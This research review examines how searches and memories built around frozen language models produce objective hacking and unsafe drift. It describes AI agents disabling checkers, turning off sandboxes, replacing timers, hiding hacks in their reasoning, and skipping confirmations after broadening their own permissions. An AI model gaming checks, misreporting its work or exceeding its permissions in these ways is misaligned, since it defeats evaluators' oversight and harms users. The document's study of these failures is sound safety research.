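In a comment on Dai's post, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes two causes of "non-myopia", the problem of a system optimizing across episodes when it should consider only the current one. If a method like PBT rewards performance across episodes, he calls the result an outer alignment failure, meaning that the training process itself rewards the wrong thing. If ordinary training rewards only the current episode and the model still comes to care about later ones, he calls it an inner alignment failure. He finds the second case quite plausible,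 because a model that cares about more than one episode might be simpler or easier for training to find.

Under this distinction, a text search that favors unwanted influence over later sessions is an outer alignment failure. The designers may have wanted each conversation to go well, but the search also rewards notes for their effect on the next one. PBT's results with one-step intervals show that a search can reward later effects even when its scoring rule doesn't explicitly include them.

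It can also be hard to infer a goal from behavior. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes away 10 points in the next episode. An agent that doesn't press the button might be planning ahead, or it might just have the goal of not pressing it, without any concern for the future. The post therefore distinguishes myopic training (how the agent was rewarded) from myopic cognition (how it makes decisions). One reader comments that ordinary policy-gradient training favors defecting in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, while selection among whole policies might favor cooperation.

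Selection may nevertheless favor text that makes the model plan. A list of useful closing lines covers only the situations on the list, while an instruction such as "think about what this customer will need next time" lets the model deal with new ones. If the instruction earns better ratings, the search will keep it, and the agent will then be aiming at later sessions because of its notes. The list could still be selected if the model's predictions about customers are poor or if planning takes too long.

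Redwood Research describes another route, which starts with the model's values. If one instance of an AI comes to want long-term influence, it has a reason to write text that gives later instances the same values. Long-term memory could then spread those values even if no outer search scores the memory.

The retailer could test whether the agent has an aim by changing what it believes about the future. In some test conversations, the retailer could tell the agent that the customer will never write again. An agent that gives version C's closing advice out of habit will probably still list the details to have ready next time, while an agent that gives the advice because of what it expects to happen in the next conversation should leave it out.

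## When the search raises the score without doing the task

A search ranks versions by their scores, which are only a proxy for how well they do the work its designers want done. The search will therefore keep a change that raises the score without improving the work as readily as it keeps a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues, who encountered this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, call it objective hacking.

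In reinforcement learning, where the reward changes a model's weights, the same failure is called reward hacking. Biddulph and Carroll count a behavior as reward hacking only if it raises the measured reward while lowering the true one, whereas objective hacking also covers a change that leaves the real problem unchanged. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Zhang and colleagues quote it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

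Unlike a lucky score, a hacked one survives retesting if the scorer still has the same flaw.

A hack can enter a search in two ways. The proposer may deliberately write something that exploits how the scorer works. It may also introduce an exploit by accident, through a mistake or an unrelated edit, and selection then keeps the exploit because it raises the score. A more honest proposer would prevent only the first kind of hack.

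### The hallucination experiment

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests on the web framework Django had all passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each had verified, but it had run none of them. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, such logs then became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its code as having passed the tests.

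The researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this fault in a run of 150 rounds. Each agent attempted only 3 SWE-bench tasks, on the reasoning that a model that invents tool calls in one task will probably do so in others. The score for each task went from 0 to 2:

- The first point depended on whether the log contained invented tool use.
- An agent could earn the second point only if the log contained none, and only by using tools in every call to the model.

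An agent's final score was its average over the three tasks.

To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call without making one. The researchers told agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions while the agents edited their code.

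Node 96 in the archive made real progress and scored 1.67, the second-highest result. An agent would get this average by scoring 2 on two tasks and 1 on the third. The versions leading up to it first improved the logging of tool use, then tried several remedies. One remedy deleted a tool call from the model's output if the program had no record of the tool running. This repair is close to a hack, because it also deletes what the checker looks for. But it keeps the false result out of the agent's context, and Zhang and colleagues found no objective hacking in node 96.

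Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still had the original fault. Its last change recorded tool calls under different names and removed the markers, which left the checker with nothing to find. A code comment describes this as a switch to a "structured format", which a reviewer could easily mistake for routine tidying. A search that returned its highest-scoring agent would have returned this one. The researchers caught it because the archive records every change to the code.

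The change alone doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check. However, Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking was more frequent when agents could see the checking functions, though they don't say by how much. Selection by score works the same way whether or not the agents can read the scorer, so the additional hacking probably came from proposals that used what the agents had read. Even with the functions hidden, the agents had a clue that the markers mattered, because they were instructed not to change them.

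### What one run can show

The run proves that a search around a frozen model can produce an agent that gets a perfect score without solving the problem. Sakana AI writes that the system removed the markers "in some cases" but gives no count, so the run doesn't show how often this happens.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports of reward hacking state, among other things, the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the scoring code, how the researchers decided what counts as an exploit, and whether the behavior persists once they close the loophole. Zhang and colleagues describe the agents' access to the checker and show the offending change, but they don't report repeated runs or a rerun with a checker that the agents couldn't disable.

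Two modifications also left little room for selection to build up the exploit gradually. The proposer wrote all of it in a single edit, and the search only had to rank the result first.

Three tasks are a weak test even if the agent doesn't game it. An agent that still invented tool calls in 20% of tasks, independently in each, would pass all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). A false pass is less likely if the fault tends to recur, as the researchers assume, but they would still need more tasks to confirm that it was fixed.

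### Exploits from random mutation

Selection can produce exploits even when nothing in the system understands the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose programs evolved through random mutation.

The researcher Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on how fast they moved, hoping they would evolve ways of walking. Some instead evolved tall, rigid bodies and gained speed by falling over, which was obvious to anyone who watched them.

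Another experiment scored programs on how closely their output matched files of correct answers. One evolved program deleted the files and got a perfect score because the scoring function didn't account for missing files. The researchers discovered this when they inspected the programs with perfect scores and found them plainly broken.

In a third case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication in the main population sped up anyway. He found that the organisms had evolved to respond to differences between the two environments and stopped copying themselves during the test.

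The last two cases would look like deliberate cheating if a language model had written the programs, so an exploit that looks cunning is poor evidence of intent. But evolution by random mutation usually tests very many variants, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's run produced about 150 agents. An exploit has to be fairly common among the proposals to turn up in a search that small. The stories are also a collection of memorable cases, so we can't infer from them how often such exploits arise.

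### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP (Zelikman et al., 2023), was an early search in which a frozen language model wrote the changes. Its improver is a program that takes another program and a scoring function, prompts the model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. STOP also runs the improver on its own code, and scores each new improver by how well the programs it produces do on a set of tasks.

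On one task, the model's solution returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. The scoring code mishandled the array and calculated an accuracy of over 1000%. This exploit was noticed because the figure was impossible, but one that produced 95% might have been missed. Returning the wrong shape is a common programming mistake, so the model could have done it by accident, and the search could still have favored the solution.

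Zelikman and colleagues also found that the model's code turned off a sandbox, which restricts what generated code can do, in fewer than 1% of attempts. In one example, the stated reason was efficiency. Turning off a safeguard is objective hacking only if it raises the score, but a search that scores only performance won't reject code for doing it.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case from a company was a search for faster kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a Sakana AI system that translates operations from PyTorch, a machine learning library, into kernels for Nvidia's CUDA platform, then searches for faster versions. In each round, several language models propose kernels, and the system compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and times the correct ones. The next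 prompt includes up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest.

The researchers used 250 operations from KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. They reported that 186 of the kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's versions, and that the median speedup of those 186 was 1.52 times. Some appeared to be more than 50 times faster. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations.

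The report appeared on February 20, 2025. A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the kernels and helped identify a flaw. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) records that Sakana AI had issued a correction by February 24. The company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

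Two other groups describe a flaw in KernelBench that fits this account. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, explains that the benchmark ran the PyTorch version immediately before the kernel it was testing. The kernel could then receive the same block of memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it, so a kernel that calculated only part of the result would pass. The *Kevin* team closed the loophole by running the new kernel first. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists kernels that do nothing as a common hack.

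The search could exploit this flaw even if the models proposing kernels don't know about it. If a bug makes a kernel skip half of its work, the kernel finishes sooner, and the leftover answer hides the bug. The search then ranks it among the fastest correct kernels and shows it to the models as an example to build on.

The correction led to a new benchmark. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 3.13 times from an updated search on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. Excluding the tasks with exploitable flaws lowered the average to 1.49. Some kernels had achieved fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and a single fake speedup of 100 adds about 0.5 to an average over 200 tasks. Some of the exploits depend on the content of the task, such as skipping operations that don't affect the output for the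 tested inputs. A model is more likely to find those by reading the task than by making a lucky mistake.

### How one exploit takes over

A hack does more damage in a search than in a single attempt because later versions can inherit it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one hacked program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its exploit spreads through the population and makes the rest of the search pointless.

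Promptbreeder's contests could spread an exploit quickly. Suppose one of its 50 units had an exploit that always won and survived every rewrite. The number of units with the exploit could double each generation, filling the population in as few as six of the 20 to 40 generations in a full run.

### Measurements from 2026

More recent work counts hacks instead of describing single cases. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark that compares speed with the limits of the hardware, automated checks rejected 589 submissions by AI agents as exploits, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common types were:

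| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers, then converting the result to pass the check | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a part of the processor's schedule that the timer doesn't cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving the correct answer during the check and reusing it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

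Low precision is a standard way to speed up calculations, so an agent could submit such a kernel without intending to cheat. But an agent is very unlikely to accidentally replace the functions that report elapsed time, so these 134 submissions are strong evidence that the models understood how the benchmark measured speed.

Hacking also becomes more common as a search goes on. An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) describes a study in which agents repeatedly revised code to improve a measurement that was easy to run, and the researchers then tested the code under more realistic conditions. The share of cases with reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Having the agent criticize its own work lowered the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the kernel tests, but it didn't help consistently on a second benchmark and sometimes made hacking worse. The increase fits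 both explanations, because a longer search produces more candidates to select from and gives the proposer more feedback about the scorer.

A search over an agent's code had the opposite result. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one agent to rewrite the code of another that does machine learning research. Over eight days, the search produced 99 rewrites and kept seven, selecting them by scores that the agent being rewritten never saw.

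The researchers then measured hacking on kernel tasks that the search had not used. The agent optimized the speed of each kernel in isolation, and the researchers inserted the optimized kernel into a program that trains a neural network to see how much of the gain remained. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one. An agent that people had developed over two years had a hacking rate of 39%. The drop from 55% to 32% is a difference of about nine combinations in a single series of rewrites, so chance may explain part of it.

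Srikanth and colleagues couldn't identify which rewrites reduced hacking. One candidate is a reminder, which the final agent adds to every request for code, that a hidden test will score the result and that the model should prefer solutions that generalize. If that reminder made the difference, the search reduced hacking by changing how the frozen model approached its work.

The final agent also patched a faulty scoring script that, on one task, crashed on every test case if any single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the evaluation when it could have exploited it. But the incentive favored an honest repair, since the patch would also have raised the agent's score by keeping one failure from wiping out the credit for the other cases. In the hallucination experiment, a similar ability to alter the evidence behind the score led to a hack.

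### Proposers that hold back

How often a search finds a hack also depends on the model that writes the proposals. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus as proposers, and found that the models seemed reluctant to suggest reward hacking. The researchers think alignment training is probably the reason.

The runs in which they didn't ask the proposers to look for hacks are the closest to an ordinary search. In the environment with misleading hints, the proposers usually discovered the hack quickly anyway. In the other two environments, they found it much less often:

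- In one, the agent answered users who asked about delusional ideas. The scorer rewarded agreement, but only if earlier conversations showed that the user trusted AI uncritically.
- In the other, the agent had to connect two words through common phrases and list every reason its answer might be wrong. The scorer read these criticisms and could mark the answer down because of them, so leaving them out raised the score.

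In each of these environments, only one of the nine ordinary runs produced a prompt that made the agent hack more than 60% of the time. The incentive to hack was present in every run, so selection pressure alone wasn't enough to produce frequent hacking within the budget of 1,000 scored answers.

A hack can also arise from prompts that don't mention it. In an earlier version of the word task, GEPA sometimes settled on prompts that told the agent never to use a weak connection and always to make the chain three words long. When the agent couldn't do both, it typically used a weak connection without admitting it. Each instruction looks reasonable by itself, so the proposer may not have intended this result. The search kept the pair simply because it scored higher.

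### Models that cheat unprompted

In other evaluations, many models also cheated without being asked to. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every coding model tested tried to hack its reward, even in an environment hardened against reward hacking, although the models varied in how often and how far they went. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the test in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. A model's earlier training can therefore lead it to cheat during a search, even if the search never changes its weights.

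Some models also break rules that they have identified. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in its own evaluations without prompting any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

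The reasons a model gives can be misleading too. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes coding experiments in which models submitted code containing a hack but didn't mention it in their reasoning or presented it there as legitimate. Node 114's comment about a structured format is therefore weak evidence that the change was innocent.

Even a low rate of cheating could matter in a search. Suppose a proposer cheated in 0.6% of its proposals, the rate at which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its test. The chance of at least one cheat in 80 independent proposals would then be 1 − 0.994⁸⁰, or about 38%. At R1-Zero's rate of 13.9%, at least one cheat would be almost certain.

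Writing a new scaffold isn't the same as taking that test, and proposals that build on each other aren't independent, so the real chances could be quite different. The search will select a cheat only if it works and outscores the honest proposals. But a model that cheats in fewer than 1 run in 100 could still easily produce a cheat among 80 proposals, and if it worked, the search would tend to select it over the others.

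## Safety lost as notes, tools and workflows accumulate

A change can also improve an agent's work and still make the agent less safe. Shao and colleagues use the term misevolution for self-improvement that causes harm in unintended ways, even without an attacker. Unlike objective hacking, misevolution often starts with an update that really helps with the task that prompted it, and the harm occurs in another task. Suppose the retailer's agent saves a note that customers dislike confirming changes. The note speeds up address corrections, but a week later the agent follows it and cancels a large order that a customer had only asked about.

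Updates can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports that evolving an agent's scaffold enabled the agent to solve some new tasks but made it fail others it could solve before.

The definition covers any harmful update, whether or not a search selected it. Most of the experiments simply give an agent the text it has accumulated and test what it does next.

### Fewer refusals after harmless work

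In one experiment, Shao and colleagues ran a coding agent called SE-Agent on 50 SWE-bench problems for three rounds. The agent used a frozen model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and distilled strategies from its attempts. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%.

The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the model neither refused nor produced a successful attack.

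However, the two prompts differed in more than the strategies. The first was a single sentence telling the model that it was a helpful coding assistant. The second also told it to use what it had learned from successful tasks to complete the current one. Either that instruction or the prompt's greater length might by itself have made the model more compliant.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by having agents complete harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated home before facing harmful ones. Attacks succeeded more often against all seven models on all three safety benchmarks when the agents used Agent Workflow Memory, a memory system that prepared procedures in advance from a fixed set of tasks.

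The other system, ReasoningBank, added lessons as the agent worked. For comparison, the researchers replaced these lessons with extra system instructions of the same average length. These are the success rates of attacks on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks:

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
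| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone therefore explains little of the increase. The comparison isn't perfect, because the extra instructions included clarifications and constraints that could have made the agents more careful. The comparison also doesn't show whether worked examples from an unrelated kind of task would do as much damage as the lessons did.

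Zhao and colleagues think the problem is that lessons from harmless tasks describe how to get things done and rarely when to stop. Annotators examined cases in which the lessons had made a safe response unsafe. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed 45% of these cases to actions that are harmless in most settings but dangerous in some, and 50% to general procedures that the agent applied where it should have refused. In the other 5%, the lessons had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly.

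Formatting mattered more in the simulated home, where it accounted for 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. Some of those agents may have seemed safe at first only because they couldn't write a valid plan, in which case the rise in successful attacks on them would partly reflect greater ability rather than less caution.

Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. Most of the loss of safety occurred early and then persisted, though a lasting loss can be small. In a run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the success rate of attacks on another benchmark rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Adding memories of refusing harmful tasks made attacks succeed less often, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

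### Separating memory from changing work

A rise in unsafe behavior over time doesn't prove that memory caused it, because the agent's work may also have changed. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 1,867 emails from one Enron employee's mailbox, dating from before the company collapsed. An email assistant with memory committed more violations as it worked through the mailbox, but so did one without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

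The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory at different stages and ran the same requests with each copy. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something it had stored. For instance, an assistant at a medical practice might answer one diabetic patient with details from another's records.

These violations became more common as memory grew, across eight memory designs. Changing the order in which the agent received the material made little difference, so content seems to matter more than order. The count leaves out any cases in which memory prevented a violation, so it measures the harm memory added, not its net effect on safety.

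### Copying what earned good ratings

Some memories encourage bad behavior more directly. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw how often its possible actions had succeeded, along with three successful interactions and three failed ones.

In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy and the agent issued a refund, because refunds had the best record. In another, the user had been shot in the chest. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, while Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call an ambulance, despite the poor record of emergency referrals.

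None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the memories. When they had the memories, the automated judge found 14 unsafe responses from GPT-5, 23 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 from Gemini 2.5 Pro in one run of the 40 cases. Human judges largely agreed. The paper's statement that top models gave unsafe responses in more than 60% of cases fits the average of these three, but GPT-5's rate was 35%.

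This experiment comes close to objective hacking. The customer-service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so an agent that issued an unnecessary refund was pursuing the goal in its instructions. Its memories indicated which action was most likely to work. The researchers had written those memories, so no search had selected them.

In a separate simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent built up its own memories. Its safety on ten test questions stayed about the same until round 60, then dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A single lucky exception could distort the retailer's notes in the same way. But the simulation was a single run with ten test questions, so it doesn't show how often such a drop would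 happen.

### Permission that spreads

An agent can also learn a reasonable lesson and apply it too widely. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note, which the software loaded in a later session with much higher stakes. In one such session, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

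Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The notes were about as harmful in everyday tasks as in coding tasks, even though the chores that produced them all involved code.

Of the 599 notes that the models wrote, 93% gave broader permission than the user had given. An accurate memory can also mislead the agent, since the two models still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of episodes when the researchers supplied the original conversation instead of a note.

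In another experiment, the agents correctly updated outdated software tests and took notes on how they had done it. They then attempted problems from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5's.

Stored tools can contain the same kind of mistake. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that might lead them to write a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. For example, a tool that unpacks any archive becomes dangerous if someone has built an archive to overwrite files outside the folder it is unpacked into.

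Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In 34.5% of cases, the stored tool was vulnerable. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without proper checks. The test had no comparison group of agents that wrote fresh code for the second task, so it doesn't show how much reusing a tool added to the risk.

The same researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. Because the malicious code was planted, this is evidence that agents vet code poorly, not that they become less safe through their own updates.

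### A workflow that rarely refuses

Shao and colleagues experimented with AFlow, a program that searches over workflows written as code. AFlow started with a workflow that asked the model Qwen2.5-72B for one answer, then tried changes for 20 rounds. The researchers selected the workflow with the highest score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

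On requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow, which looks harmless, asks the model for three independent solutions and then has it choose one. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step could favor a more detailed and more harmful answer. In one case, the model chose code that contacted an attacker's server rather than code that only printed a message.

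Making three attempts could account for most of the lost refusals. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the last step never chooses a refusal if it has an alternative. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048.

The calculation gives 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. It is only a rough guide, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, but it shows how a workflow can remove most refusals even if the model is no more willing to answer any single request.

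Shao and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-72B a memory of programming tasks. They concluded that changes to its workflow reduced its safety more than the memory did, which is true of successful attacks but not of refusals. Successful attacks rose by 28.7 percentage points with the new workflow and 21.9 with memory, while refusals fell by 30.7 and 34.4 points.

### SEABench's search for failures

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that update themselves while working as a personal assistant. The agent can access 89 files of emails, appointments, bank records and other data belonging to a fictional user. Each of the 48 sequences has five tasks during which the agent can update itself, followed by five safety tests.

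In each sequence, the agent can edit only one of three parts of itself: its standing instructions (the "controller"), how it handles memory, or its tools and skills. During the first five tasks, a judge tells the agent how well it completed the work, but never whether it acted safely. A paired agent that makes no updates takes the same safety tests.

In one sequence, an agent that had been filling in insurance forms wrote itself a permanent rule to include full member numbers in all work on benefits. It later included the user's insurance and bank account numbers in a message telling a friend that the user might be late for dinner.

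Across three models, the agents that had updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their partners without updates failed none. The zero results from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept only tests that the partner passed, then had a model rewrite each one up to five times, looking for a version that the updated agent would fail and the partner would pass. After the rewrites, the message about dinner explicitly asked for member numbers and banking details. The 316 failures therefore show that updates can lead to unsafe behavior, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

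Das and colleagues also report results for every version of the tests that the search tried, which gives a fairer comparison. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, while their partners failed 833, or 24%. Both agents failed in 591 of these attempts, only the updated agent in 514, and only its partner in 242, so the updated agent was sometimes the safer of the two.

If the updates had no effect on safety, rewriting the tests shouldn't have made one agent fail consistently more often than the other. The gap in failure rates is therefore good evidence that the updates affected safety. Its size is less reliable, because the search targeted the updated agents' weaknesses. The statistical analysis also treats different versions of the same test as independent, which overstates the certainty.

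These are the updated agents' failures on the final 720 tests:

| Group | Failures in 240 tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | 134 | 55.8% |
| Controller | 93 | 38.8% |
| Memory | 89 | 37.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 146 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98 | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 30.0% |

Tools may be riskier because they turn a mistake into code that the agent can run again. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked. The ranking of models is harder to interpret because Kimi K2.5 also rewrote the tests and judged the answers. The search may have been better at finding failures in some models than in others.

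On the same tests, the updates raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. Completion rose for eight of the nine combinations of model and surface, but fell by 12.5 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 with tools and skills because the new tools didn't suit other tasks. Updates can therefore make an agent both less safe and less useful.

### Harmless histories that carried over little harm

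One study found that agents caused almost no harm after working only on harmless tasks. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, then used its saved skills on three harmless tasks in a new session. On average, the agents caused harm in 13.1% of the new tasks when half of the 18 earlier tasks were malicious, and in 1.5% when all 18 were harmless. The rate stayed near zero for agents that saved no skills.

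This is consistent with the loss of refusals in the other experiments, because an agent that adds nothing harmful to an ordinary task could still carry out a harmful request. Mao and colleagues tested for harmful additions, while Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested for compliance with harmful requests.

The low average may also hide worse cases. In a separate experiment with two of the combinations, harm in the new session averaged 16.0% before the agents had seen any malicious tasks. If those two accounted for all the harm after harmless histories, the average across all 21 would be

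2 × 16.0/21 ≈ 1.5%.

The two results would then agree, but most combinations would be safe and two would not.

The method of saving skills also mattered, at least when the history included malicious tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, but only 15 caused harm in the new session. With the EvoSkill method, harm ranged from 25.3% to 30.7% across four agents. With SkillOpt, it was zero on all four by the main judge's count. On one of them, SkillOpt had saved very general unsafe skills that the agent never retrieved. Those skills could still cause harm if the way the agent retrieves them changed.

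### Is selection to blame?

The experiments agree that useful text from ordinary work can make a frozen model less safe on tasks unlike those that produced it. They disagree about how large the effect is, and some models and memory systems show very little of it. In most of them, later results didn't decide which text survived:

| Experiment | Where the stored text comes from | Do later results decide what stays? |
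|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues: coding strategies | A model distills earlier attempts | No |
| Shao and colleagues: 40 test cases | Researchers write the memories | No |
| Shao and colleagues: 100 conversations | Software records each action and its rating | No, but the agent sees the ratings |
| Shao and colleagues: reused tools | The agent saves a tool from an earlier task | No |
| Shao and colleagues: AFlow | A search proposes workflows | Yes |
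| Zhao and colleagues | A model distills harmless tasks | No |
| Liang and colleagues | The agent writes a note | No |
| Das and colleagues | The agent revises its own text after feedback | No |
| Mao and colleagues | Various methods save and revise skills | Depends on the method |

Even the AFlow experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the researchers compared only the first workflow with the winner. The losing workflows might have been just as unsafe. Mao and colleagues compared several methods on the same tasks, but the methods also differ in how they write and retrieve skills.

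Selecting skills for usefulness might even reduce harm. Mao and colleagues tested a version of their safety system that used information about each skill's usefulness but not its risk. With two of the methods on one agent, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 8.0% and raised the share of tasks completed from 53.3% to 72.0%. This version also edited and retired skills, so ranking them by usefulness may not have caused the improvement.

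The effect of selection on caution should depend on how much caution lowers the score. If the retailer's customers don't mind being asked to confirm an order, selection should not favor notes that lack the line telling the agent to ask. If the question annoys them and lowers ratings, notes without that line will be copied more often. AFlow could lose refusals as a side effect, because making several attempts both improved its programming score and made refusals rarer.

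A direct test of the effect of selection by score would compare the safety of agents from searches that differ only in whether they keep versions by score or at random. Pilgrim and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their simulated market, but they measured accuracy and token use, not safety. SEABench compares agents that update with paired agents that don't, so it measures only the combined effect of everything the updating agents wrote and kept.

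## Changing what the search can reward

Designers can deal with unwanted text by changing how the scorer rates it, how long a period of later results the score covers, which edits the agent can make, or how the agent uses the text afterwards. Each remedy has a drawback, usually lower performance, extra testing or more work for people.

### Giving the scorer fewer weaknesses

The easiest remedy is to hide the checking code from the agent and the proposer. In the hallucination experiment, this made objective hacking less frequent but didn't stop node 114, because the agent's own code wrote the markers that the checker looked for. A safer design would have a program outside the agent record each tool call. Hiding the scorer also makes failures harder to diagnose for proposers like GEPA's, which use the scorer's comments to work out what went wrong.

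Another remedy is to hold out fresh tasks. The agents in Hyperagents had no access to the final test tasks. For paper review and math grading, where Zhang and colleagues expected more overfitting, the search also chose parents by their scores on a separate validation set. They note that withholding the test tasks prevents leaks but doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores used during the search.

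### Putting safety into the score

A search can also score safety directly. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) built on Meta Agent Search but rated each scaffold on both capability and safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 10 new scaffolds in each of 20 generations, starting from seven handwritten designs. The program grouped scaffolds with similar code and, within each group, used a Pareto rule like GEPA's to keep those with the best trade-offs between the two scores. Claude then edited one of the kept scaffolds or combined two.

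The safety test used prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of a model. A judge model checked each answer against yes-or-no questions based on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The researchers ran the search three times, each with a different capability benchmark. The safest of the starting scaffolds scored 40.8% on safety and 85.2% on a separate test of helpfulness. These are the results for the evolved scaffolds:

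| Run | Capability of safest starting scaffold | Evolved capability | Evolved safety | Evolved helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 71.4 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| General knowledge | 79.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.8 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |
| Graduate-level science, highest safety score | 30.8 | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety improvement of 79.4%, which matches the average relative gain over the safest starting scaffold in the first three rows. Safety more than doubled in two of the runs but rose by only about a fifth in the science run, where the confidence intervals overlap. They also say capability held steady or rose, but the scaffold chosen for reading comprehension scored lower than six of the seven starting designs.

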